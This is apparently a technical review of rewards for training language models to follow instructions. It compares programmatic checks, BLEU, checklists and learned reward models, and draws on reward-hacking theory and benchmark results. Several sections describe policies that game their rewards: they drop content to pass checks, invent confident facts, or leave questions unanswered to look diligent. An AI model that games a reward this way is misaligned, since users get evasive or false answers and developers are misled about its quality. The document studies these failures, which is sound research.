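*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the outcome with the starting point. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives a robot a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the true goal, that depends on only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

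Their example is a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four values can go below zero, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. If the system lowers diversity and well-being at the same rate to raise revenue and engagement equally, the total first rises to 20, when all four values are 5. The values end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

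Another theorem explains the early rise. Near the starting point, the true total improves if the proxy includes the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource and the robot wastes no resources. A starting model that answers well but often breaks constraints may meet these conditions, so a short training run on programmatic checks could help even if a long one does harm.

For text, a word limit makes the shared resource literal. Two other assumptions are doubtful:

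- **The proxy always rewards more of what it measures.** A pass/fail check doesn't. Once a 55-word explanation of the sky meets all four constraints, cutting it to ten words earns nothing extra. But a policy samples its responses, and each sentence is another chance to slip. If every sentence has a 10% chance of containing a comma, five sentences pass 59% of the time and one sentence passes 90% of the time. The average reward can therefore still favour dropping content, most of all when the constraint is hard.
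- **Optimisation is complete.** Training runs end, and a KL penalty makes each move away from the starting model costly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot could hold every omitted attribute fixed, each gain on a suitable proxy would be a true gain. The penalty is a crude version of this, because it discourages useful and harmful changes alike.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies a developer could optimise without any risk of making the true reward worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

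J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's average proxy reward and J₂ its average true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Suppose each of the four constraints in the sky prompt is worth one point, a real explanation is worth v points, and the proxy counts only the constraints. If each policy always wrote the same response, the proxy would be unhackable as long as v was at most 1, because meeting one more constraint would always make up for a missing explanation. However, most people value a real explanation more than any one constraint.

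Even this exception disappears when outputs are sampled randomly. Suppose v is 0.5. One policy never explains the sky and always meets three constraints, so it averages 3 on both measures. Another always explains the sky, and meets three constraints 90% of the time and two otherwise. It averages 2.9 on the proxy and 3.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower. The same reversal occurs for any positive v if the second policy misses a constraint rarely enough. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The same holds if the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, but any finite set of policies allows other unhackable proxies.

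Language models sample their responses, but the theorem assumes a set of policies that includes every small change in the probabilities, and a network with a few billion parameters can't make all those changes independently. The two-policy example doesn't need that assumption. Skalse and colleagues themselves raise a more serious reservation, that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. By their count, true performance suffered in five of the nine cases in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards. The theorem also applies to any human-labelled reward model that doesn't rank policies exactly as people would, so it gives no reason to prefer either kind of reward.

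*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms closer to what experiments measure. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. To apply this definition to text, a researcher has to decide how much constraint satisfaction and response quality each count towards the true reward. If constraint satisfaction rises while quality falls, those weights determine whether the result counts as hacking.

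### The term that programmatic checks leave out

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use Bayes' rule to identify what IF-RLVR omits. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. The aim is a response with a high probability under p(y | x, c), a target distribution over responses to the request and constraints together. Bayes' rule gives

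p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. After taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is the log-probability that the response meets the constraints. If code can check this, the probability is 1 or 0, so the term is 0 or minus infinity. The usual reward replaces this term with the share of constraints met, which gives partial credit. The second term is the log-probability of the response given the request alone. "Scatter scatter. Is there anything else?" is a very unlikely answer to a plain question about the sky, but no programmatic check measures how unlikely it is.

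The equation holds for any probability distribution, so it can't show by itself that training will go wrong. It also equates quality with probability, which is risky once a real model supplies the probabilities. Suppose a 50-token explanation has an average log-probability of −1 per token and an eight-token evasion averages −5. The totals are −50 and −40, so the evasion scores higher. Yoon and colleagues use the average per token, which reverses the order but is no longer the quantity in Bayes' rule. They also found that policies could game a reward based directly on this average.

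Although the reward lacks the second term, the training objective may contain something similar. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y | x, c) = π₀(y | x, c) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof: the objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence of the policy from π*, so it is highest when the two are identical. In logarithms, the formula adds log π₀ to r/β. The starting model thus fills the place of log p(y | x), except that it sees the constraints as well as the request.

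With a pass/fail reward, this optimum preserves the relative probabilities of the passing responses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses from the starting model pass, and that 40 of those explain the sky. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, each passing response becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to each failing one. Nearly every response now passes, but 80% of the passing responses still explain the sky, because they all gained by the same factor. Quality falls only if the starting model's passing responses were worse than its others. If β is zero, the optimum no longer has to preserve these proportions, so quality can fall even when that condition isn't met.

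Actual training may not reach this optimum. Yoon and colleagues report that quality fell when the penalty was small, and that a penalty large enough to prevent this left little gain in constraint satisfaction. Researchers could look for the cause by comparing the trained policy's responses with passing responses sampled from the starting model. If the starting model's passing responses were equally poor, the constraints themselves would explain the loss.

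### Omission error and estimation error

Let S be the value of meeting the constraints and Q the value of answering the request well. A reward made of programmatic checks approximates S but omits Q (*omission error*). A human-labelled reward model estimates S + Q, with an *estimation error* e that varies between responses.

Even if the reward's error e averages zero over ordinary responses, it won't average zero over the responses that training reinforces, because a high score can come from a good response or a large positive error. Suppose that true value and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is then, on average, about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both true value and error. If the scores had no error, its true value would be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

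Training can also exploit recurring errors in a reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two learned reward models that couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. One gave too much reward for confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave too much reward for displays of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of neutral factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Neither reward model penalised or gave extra reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and the policies did this about as often as before. Larger reward models supplied the training labels, so the experiment concerns errors in learning a reward, not errors by human labellers. It also suggests that a quality missing from a reward needn't decline unless something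 in the reward competes with it.

The two errors can occur together. A faulty program misjudges the constraint it checks, and labellers who miss a false claim leave accuracy out of their preferences. The theories still lead to different expectations about training.

If the main weakness of computed rewards is that they leave out some requirements, trained policies should meet more constraints, even when independent code checks them, but lose qualities that could be predicted from reading the reward code. These losses should be largest when constraints are hard or limits are tight, and small when meeting a constraint doesn't compete with the content. Adding a separate score for response quality should prevent the losses, but more accurate constraint checks wouldn't.

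If estimation error is the main weakness of human-labelled reward models, quality should improve at first, then level off or fall while the reward keeps rising. The features the policy exploits should differ between reward models and be hard to identify without studying each model's scores. New labels on the policy's latest responses should reduce the problem. The models should be especially inaccurate on exact requirements, such as a limit of 487 words, because few labellers count words.

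## How well each reward agrees with human judgements of finished responses

The theories suggest that a computed reward will miss much of what people like in a response, and that a reward model trained on preferences will be poor at checking exact requirements. Researchers can test both ideas without training a policy by scoring existing responses with each reward and counting how often the higher-scoring response is the one labelled better. The labels can record which response a person preferred or which response broke a constraint, and reward models match the preference labels much more often than the constraint labels.

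### BLEU and reward models on ordinary requests

Before training with BLEU, Chang and colleagues measured how often the response with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred. They took about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They left out ties and very short or very long texts. The data had no reference answers, so the team used other language models to write some. The response that overlapped more with these references received the higher score.

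| Rule for choosing | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

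The last row has two figures because Chang and colleagues give 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% where they describe the experiment. BLEU trails the larger model by 1.4 points on the first figure and 3.4 on the second. With 900 comparisons, chance alone can move each figure by about 3 points, so BLEU and the reward models are close either way. Some of this agreement means little, because a length rule that ignores the content of the responses still beats a coin toss by 15 points, compared with 24 for BLEU.

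BLEU also used up to five reference answers from some of the best models of early 2025, while the reward models had only the prompt and the two responses. The 74.2% therefore depends on the quality of those references as much as on the formula. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote the references, BLEU did worse than the length rule, probably because such a model gets many facts and instructions wrong, and a response that shares its wording may well share its mistakes.

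BLEU tends to agree less with users when the references are much longer than the responses, even if a strong model wrote them. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the correlation between this length mismatch and agreement with users was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched word sequences in long texts obscure the informative ones. The brevity penalty may also contribute, because with very long references it makes BLEU start to behave like the length rule. If two responses have 100 and 120 words, the penalty alone gives the longer one more than twice the score of the shorter one against a 450-word reference, but only about 30% more against a 160-word reference.

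Overlap with good references can capture both facts and constraints. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, stated once in Ukrainian and once in English. The better response matched the reference by labelling each language and giving the figure as 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, while the other response scored 0.10.

On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The same expression can be written differently in two correct solutions, and the software that splits text into words for BLEU handles equations poorly. A wrong solution can also match most of the reference's working and differ only in the final number.

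A combination of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users more often than either did alone. The team standardised both scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then averaged them. They infer that the two scores measure different aspects of a response. If two scores are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 56% of pairs and they disagree on 37.5%. When they disagree, the score with the larger margin determines which response has the higher average. If that score is right in 60% of the disagreements, the combination is right on about 79% of all pairs, but if it is right in only half of them, the combination is right on 75%, the same as each score alone.

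I would be cautious about applying these figures to text with several constraints. Chatbot Arena users mostly ask ordinary questions. The comparisons also come from a dataset published in 2023, and the chatbots in it were much weaker than the models that wrote the references. A reference from a much more capable model makes it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Checklist scores on RewardBench

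*RewardBench* (2024), the best-known test set for reward models, contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Some of its labels don't come from human preference votes. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the coding pairs compare correct code with buggy code, and the safety pairs depend on whether the model should have refused. Agreement with RewardBench's labels therefore partly measures accuracy.

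Viswanathan and colleagues tested their checklist scores on it in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. This time the model that wrote the checklists saw only the prompt, without any sample responses. The comparison below includes ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Category | Checklist score | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 80.7% | 76.8% |
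| Safety | 71.4% | 90.5% |
| Reasoning | 88.5% | 97.3% |

The checklist scored higher only on Chat Hard, which includes pairs built to mislead a judge, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored higher than both there, at 89.9%. The low safety score is unsurprising, because a checklist drawn from a harmful request tends to list what the user wanted, so a refusal fails most of the items. Viswanathan and colleagues say they didn't design the method to replace safety training.

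The same team published individual scores for a few hand-picked examples. Two acceptable responses to the request for a sentence with "dense" got 97.3 and 96.6 from the checklist judge, but 33.1 and 8.0 from the Skywork model. An algorithm training on the Skywork scores would treat that gap as a strong preference, though most readers would see little difference in quality. The Skywork model did well on another example, where it scored the correct Spanish translation far above the jumble, while the judge without a checklist gave both 100.

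### Whether reward models notice a broken constraint

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, reversed the test by labelling responses according to whether they met a constraint. The benchmark's Precise IF section has 160 prompts from real users, each with one added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u or ending every sentence with an emoji. For each prompt, the team used a program to find one response that complied and three that didn't, all from the same language model to keep their quality similar. A reward model succeeds if it gives the compliant response the highest score, so guessing yields 25%.

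Another part, Focus, has the same four-way format but tests relevance. In each item, three of the four responses answer a slightly altered question, such as one about the consequences of the atomic bombings when the user asked for the arguments for and against using the bomb.

| Model | Precise IF | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 61.9% | 80.5% |
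| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 37.5% | 91.7% |

The last row shows the 27-billion-parameter model from Chang and colleagues' study. It detects an off-topic answer more than nine times in ten, but picks the one response that obeys the constraint just over a third of the time. A programmatic check would score 100% on Precise IF, because it produced the labels, but would be useless on Focus.

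Newer reward models do better on Precise IF. The introduction to *RewardBench 2* puts the leading models below 40%, but the paper's results include one at 66.3%. Using a larger base model doesn't seem to help. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same mixture of preference data, one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 44.4% and one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 41.9%, a difference well within the noise for 160 prompts. Starting from an instruction-tuned model did help, raising the score from 36.2% to 44.4% for both Llama and Qwen.

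Human labellers do not account for all of this. Most of that mixture was the Tülu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o rated, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on that data alone scored 35.6%. A likelier cause is that one overall choice gives little information about any single constraint, whether a person or a model makes it.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more recent test. Its 842 instructions have 5.4 constraints on average, and many include earlier conversation turns or a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot). Students judged whether each response met each constraint, except for constraints that a program could check. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

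The task is to rank about seven responses to the same instruction. Kendall's tau, given here on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how well the ranking agrees with human judgements. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order as the human ranking, and a tau of 0.13 means about 57% are. General language models did the task twice, once by answering a yes/no question for each constraint on a human-checked list and once by comparing whole responses without a list, which is the only method reward models can use.

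| Judge | With a checklist | Without |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | 0.133 |

The Skywork model, which led on Precise IF, also did best among the dedicated reward models on this benchmark, but it ordered the responses only slightly better than chance. Precise IF adds one conspicuous constraint to a prompt, whereas two responses in this benchmark may differ on only one of five constraints, and the user may have stated that constraint several turns earlier.

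The checklist column is relevant to computed rewards because it tests judges that developers have used to train policies. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which graded the responses in the checklist method, was poor at spotting violations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violations it found with the share of its reported violations that were real, was 0.25, compared with 0.46 for QwQ-32B and 0.74 for people. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 graded scores, whereas Wen's team used yes/no verdicts, so the judge may have done better in their system. But QwQ-32B was also the better judge of soft constraints in the VerIF experiments. Reasoning before answering appears to matter. When Wen and colleagues switched it off in GLM-4.6, another large model, tau fell from 0.42 to 0.28. A majority vote over five answers raised it to 0.48, and adding more votes did not improve it further.

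Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, which code can often check anyway. Style and situation constraints can't be checked by code, and there the judges fell furthest behind people. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, so a judge may become less reliable as the policy it is training improves.

Both benchmarks leave out cases where meeting a constraint conflicts with the overall quality of the response. Malik and colleagues dropped the strictest word-level constraints because meeting them spoiled the responses, and they say it isn't clear whether a poor response that meets a constraint should beat a good one that misses it. Wen's annotators removed pairs in which the less compliant response was better in other respects. These choices make the labels cleaner, but they also mean that neither benchmark tests how a reward ranks "Scatter scatter. Is there anything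 else?" against a good explanation with one forbidden comma. That comparison matters most when a reward covers only constraints.

### How good the human labels are

A reward's agreement with human judgements is less informative when people disagree with each other. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries of online posts. For one post, about a road trip, 22 annotators split evenly between the two summaries, while for another all 22 chose the same one.

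Over the whole dataset, two annotators agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Their agreement rose to around 95% when they discussed the comparisons, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversight or different readings of the task, and less from lasting differences in taste.

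This limits the scores a reward can reach. If any two annotators agree on 72% of comparisons, a reward that always picks the response most people prefer will match a single annotator's choice between 72% and 83% of the time. The figure is 72% if every comparison is either unanimous or an even split, and 83% if the majority is the same size in every comparison. Chatbot Arena votes may be more or less noisy than judgements of summaries, and Chang and colleagues removed the ties. But if the noise is roughly similar, the 74% to 78% in their study is close to the most any reward could achieve, and a difference of two or three points between rewards is weak evidence that one is better.

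Disagreement also affects what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each and checked their scores against expert ratings of other summaries. The set with the most disputed comparisons gave the least accurate model. The most accurate model came from a mixture of easy and disputed comparisons rather than from the set with the most agreement.

The models also differed in which qualities they measured well. The one trained on near-unanimous choices tracked factual consistency with the source best (Kendall's tau of 0.75, against 0.35 for the mixture-trained model), while the mixture-trained model did better on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) and coherence. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, reached 0.59 on factual consistency, ahead of the mixture-trained model. A developer who filters human labels for agreement therefore also chooses,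 probably unintentionally, which qualities the reward model will measure.

Collecting more labels averages out noise of this sort, but not a bias that annotators share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error fairly well but give too little weight to factual mistakes. They also varied how assertive the responses sounded, and found that annotators under-reported factual errors in assertive text. A reward model that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore score confident errors too highly. The agreement figures can't show whether the preference for longer responses in the Chatbot Arena votes is a similar bias or whether longer responses were better on average.

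Later studies have not found people much more consistent. When two of Chang's co-authors compared responses from two trained policies in 2025, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference. That corresponds to about 67% raw agreement if each favoured the two policies equally often. Agreement is higher on narrower questions. Wen's annotators, who judged one constraint at a time, reached a kappa of 0.67 on the first pass and 0.87 after cross-checking. Even so, fresh annotators missed or misjudged enough violations to score only 0.74 on that part of the test, so a program is still more reliable for anything it can count.

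### Choosing a response and training a policy

A reward that works well for choosing among existing responses can still work badly for training a language model. Malik and colleagues tested both uses. In the first, called best-of-N sampling, a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87.

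Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO, and higher benchmark scores no longer reliably led to better results. One reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised the policy's average on a set of nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.2. Another, with a score of 72.9, raised it only to 54.5, although it had been much better than the first at selecting responses. The second was built on a Llama model, while the policy and the first reward model both came from the Tülu family. They conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage. Among the reward models that did, benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 led to almost the same result. Very low scores did predict failure. A reward model trained on deliberately reversed preferences lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

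Other studies have also found only a weak link between a reward's agreement with human judgements and its usefulness in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores were associated with worse results after training. In the BLEU study, agreement with users and the success of the trained policy had a correlation of 0.34 across the reference models. Viswanathan and colleagues found that reward models that beat their checklist on *RewardBench* were generally less useful for training.

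Part of the explanation is that nobody wrote the responses in these benchmarks to score highly on the reward being tested. A reward that ranks 77% of ordinary pairs correctly may still give its highest scores to an odd kind of text that ordinary models almost never write. Such text would hardly affect the agreement figure, but a policy trained on the reward could learn to produce little else.

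## Training the same model with different rewards

To compare rewards, researchers train copies of one model with the same prompts and algorithm, changing only the reward. If one copy ends up better, the reward is the likely cause. Few experiments isolate the reward this completely, because the choice of reward often also affects which responses the training uses or how many steps it takes.

In most of these experiments, as in the VerIF ablations, the policies gained most on tests that resembled their reward. Two early studies used reward models trained only on people's choices. The recent studies mostly used public reward models trained partly on language models' labels, so these studies are weaker evidence about human labels.

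### ROUGE and METEOR against human labels

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labellers for more than 60,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on them. To compare these models with ROUGE, they used each for best-of-N sampling from the same supervised model. As N grew, the human-judged quality of summaries picked using ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than that of summaries picked using the reward models. This test didn't train a policy on either reward. It also favoured the reward models somewhat, since the same kind of labeller supplied the training data and judged the results.

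In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) updated the policy on CommonGen, a task in which a model receives a few concepts, such as "man", "throw" and "frisbee", and has to write a sensible sentence that uses them all. The policy was a 220-million-parameter model that had already learned the task from examples. They then trained one version with METEOR as the reward. METEOR measures overlap with reference sentences and also gives credit for related word forms and synonyms.

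For the other version, crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of sentences for common sense and fluency, with three workers per pair. They agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An 11-billion-parameter model learned to predict the majority choice and reached 69.5 on a measure where guessing gives 50.

New crowdworkers preferred the preference-trained policy's output 682 times (54%) and the METEOR-only policy's output 587 times (46%). Ramamurthy and colleagues report p < 0.01, but if three workers judged each pair, as in the training data, the judgements weren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The preference reward also appears to have kept METEOR and added a penalty for missing concepts. If so, the experiment measured how much human preferences add to a computed reward, and the gain from 417 labelled pairs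 was small.

The same study trained the policy on other automatic scores, one at a time. CIDEr gives extra weight to distinctive word sequences, SPICE compares the objects and relations that two sentences describe, and coverage is the percentage of required concepts that appear. These are the results with PPO:

| Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0.321 | 16.4 | 0.299 | 94.5 |
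| METEOR | 0.327 | 16.8 | 0.295 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 0.316 | 15.5 | 0.283 | 96.3 |
| SPICE | 0.319 | 16.2 | 0.288 | 96.5 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score, but training on CIDEr lowered CIDEr and training on SPICE lowered SPICE, so using a metric as the reward doesn't always improve the score on that metric. This may be because the rollouts were sampled randomly, while the test used beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence. Ramamurthy and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that such a mismatch between training and testing can produce high training rewards and low test scores.

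On CommonGen, all three rewards raised coverage, the task's one explicit constraint. But crowdworkers didn't rate sentences from the policies with added reinforcement learning higher than those from the supervised model.

### BLEU against a reward model

By 2025, the starting models were far stronger, and overlap with a reference worked much better as a reward. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. They first gave Llama supervised training because it could hardly handle chat prompts. They trained one copy of each model with BLEU as the reward and another with the score from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. Skywork's preference data combines human ratings with a larger number of pairs that language models wrote or ranked.

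Two other treatments serve as controls. One used a random number as the reward, and the other trained the model to imitate the reference answers directly (supervised tuning). The scores below are averages over four benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
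| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with BLEU scored 1.3 points lower overall than the one trained with the reward model. The whole gap came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, where the BLEU policy scored 70.8 and the reward-model policy scored 76.8. On the other three benchmarks, their scores were within 0.6 points. The random reward barely helped this model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains depend on what the reward measures.

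With one pass through the data, supervised tuning took far fewer steps than GRPO. When Chang and colleagues gave it the same number of steps (last row of the table), it beat GRPO with the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. Both methods learn from the same reference answers, so most of BLEU's success probably comes from the references, and a developer who has good ones may not need reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair.

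In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the BLEU policy's score depended greatly on the references. With the dataset's own references, partly written by people, it averaged 45.3, compared with 44.1 for a policy trained with the reward model. It averaged 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latter being practically the same as with no training. Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut off every rollout at 512, so the policy usually could not match their length.

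The choice of prompts mattered too. Chang and colleagues selected prompts on which the starting model's answers had very low BLEU. When they instead used 1,000 prompts on which BLEU was already high, the policy scored 33.4, slightly worse than before training. The choice mattered less with the reward model. Training on the prompts that it scored lowest gave 45.8, almost the same as training on those with the lowest BLEU.

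The judge in these benchmarks is a language model, so the team also had two of its members compare 120 pairs of responses from the 7-billion-parameter policies. They hid which policy wrote each response and removed openers such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!" that would have revealed it. One annotator found the BLEU policy's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Because these figures include ties, the second annotator, who preferred the reward-model policy outright in 47.5% of pairs, may have preferred the BLEU policy outright in fewer. The results support the claim that the two policies are similar in quality, but they don't show that either is better.

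BLEU did better on factual accuracy, which Chang and colleagues measured with VeriScore. VeriScore splits a response into claims and checks each one against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that the results support with whether the response contains enough supported claims.

| Question set | BLEU | Reward model | Supervised, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 60.5 | 60.7 | 45.0 |
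| LongFact | 89.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
| AskHistorians | 54.2 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

The reward-model and BLEU policies tied on FreshQA but differed in style. The reward-model policy wrote answers almost twice as long, with more supported claims but also more unsupported ones. Search results supported 56.0% of its claims, compared with 63.9% for the BLEU policy. This is consistent with each reward improving what it measures, since a response that shares more wording with a good reference also tends to share more of its facts.

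VeriScore also makes mistakes. When asked about the age of the oldest living person, all three policies named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birthday. VeriScore rejected the birthdays, but in each response it accepted at least one version of the claim that she was the oldest person alive. It also doesn't test whether a response answers the question.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model satisfies constraints. More than a quarter of the prompts in the data pool came from a Tülu 3 collection with checkable constraints, but the study doesn't report IFEval scores. Its results show that training with BLEU as the reward can produce a capable general assistant, but not whether that assistant follows constraints such as a word limit.

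### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports results on constraint benchmarks. All the policies in its main comparison started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. They were then trained with DPO on pairs of responses to WildChat prompts, and the reward determined which response in each pair was preferred.

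The reward models were Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and ArmoRM, whose training data combines ratings by people and by GPT-4. As a further comparison, the checklist method's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also scored whole responses without a checklist. It used a nearly identical prompt and the same number of samples.

| Reward | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
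|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The IFEval figures are prompt-level accuracies, and the FollowBench figures are the same kind of accuracy averaged over five difficulty levels. InFoBench breaks each instruction into yes/no questions, almost exactly as the checklist reward does. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have a judge compare whole answers, much as in preference data. The checklist policy led on the three constraint benchmarks, and the Skywork policy led on the two general ones.

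The Skywork policy's lead on AlpacaEval is partly due to its longer responses. When AlpacaEval corrects for length, the policy's lead over the checklist policy falls from 8.6 points to 4.4 (41.5 to 37.1), which is still a clear win for the reward model on general requests. One exception to the pattern is ArmoRM, which came within a point of the checklist on InFoBench although it was not trained to check whether responses meet individual requirements.

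On IFEval, the checklist's advantage depends on how strictly responses are scored. The policy trained with it gained 2.3 points over the starting model under loose scoring and 0.1 under strict scoring. With 541 prompts, chance can easily move a score by 2 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues mention moderate variance on this benchmark. The Skywork policy gained 0.8 points under loose scoring but lost 4.5 under strict scoring. Training with the Skywork model apparently encouraged bold and italic text or extra opening and closing lines, which only strict scoring penalises. The policy could still meet the constraints in the body of the text, but a user who needs exact output would see more failures.

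The same model scored responses with the checklist and as the unaided judge. Training on its checklist scores improved the policy on every benchmark in the table, while training on its unaided scores made the policy worse on all of them. Asking separate questions about a response seems to matter more here than the size of the model that answers them. Size may still have contributed to the checklist's lead over the reward models, which were much smaller than the judge.

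FollowBench also reports results by type of constraint. The checklist helped most with content constraints, which narrow what an answer has to discuss, such as asking it to consider how inflation might affect a central bank's decision. The policy trained with the checklist met all constraints in 66.4% of these cases, compared with 60.0% for the starting model, 58.4% for ArmoRM and 52.8% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the checklist makes a policy attend to the whole instruction, while other rewards let it attend to only parts of it.

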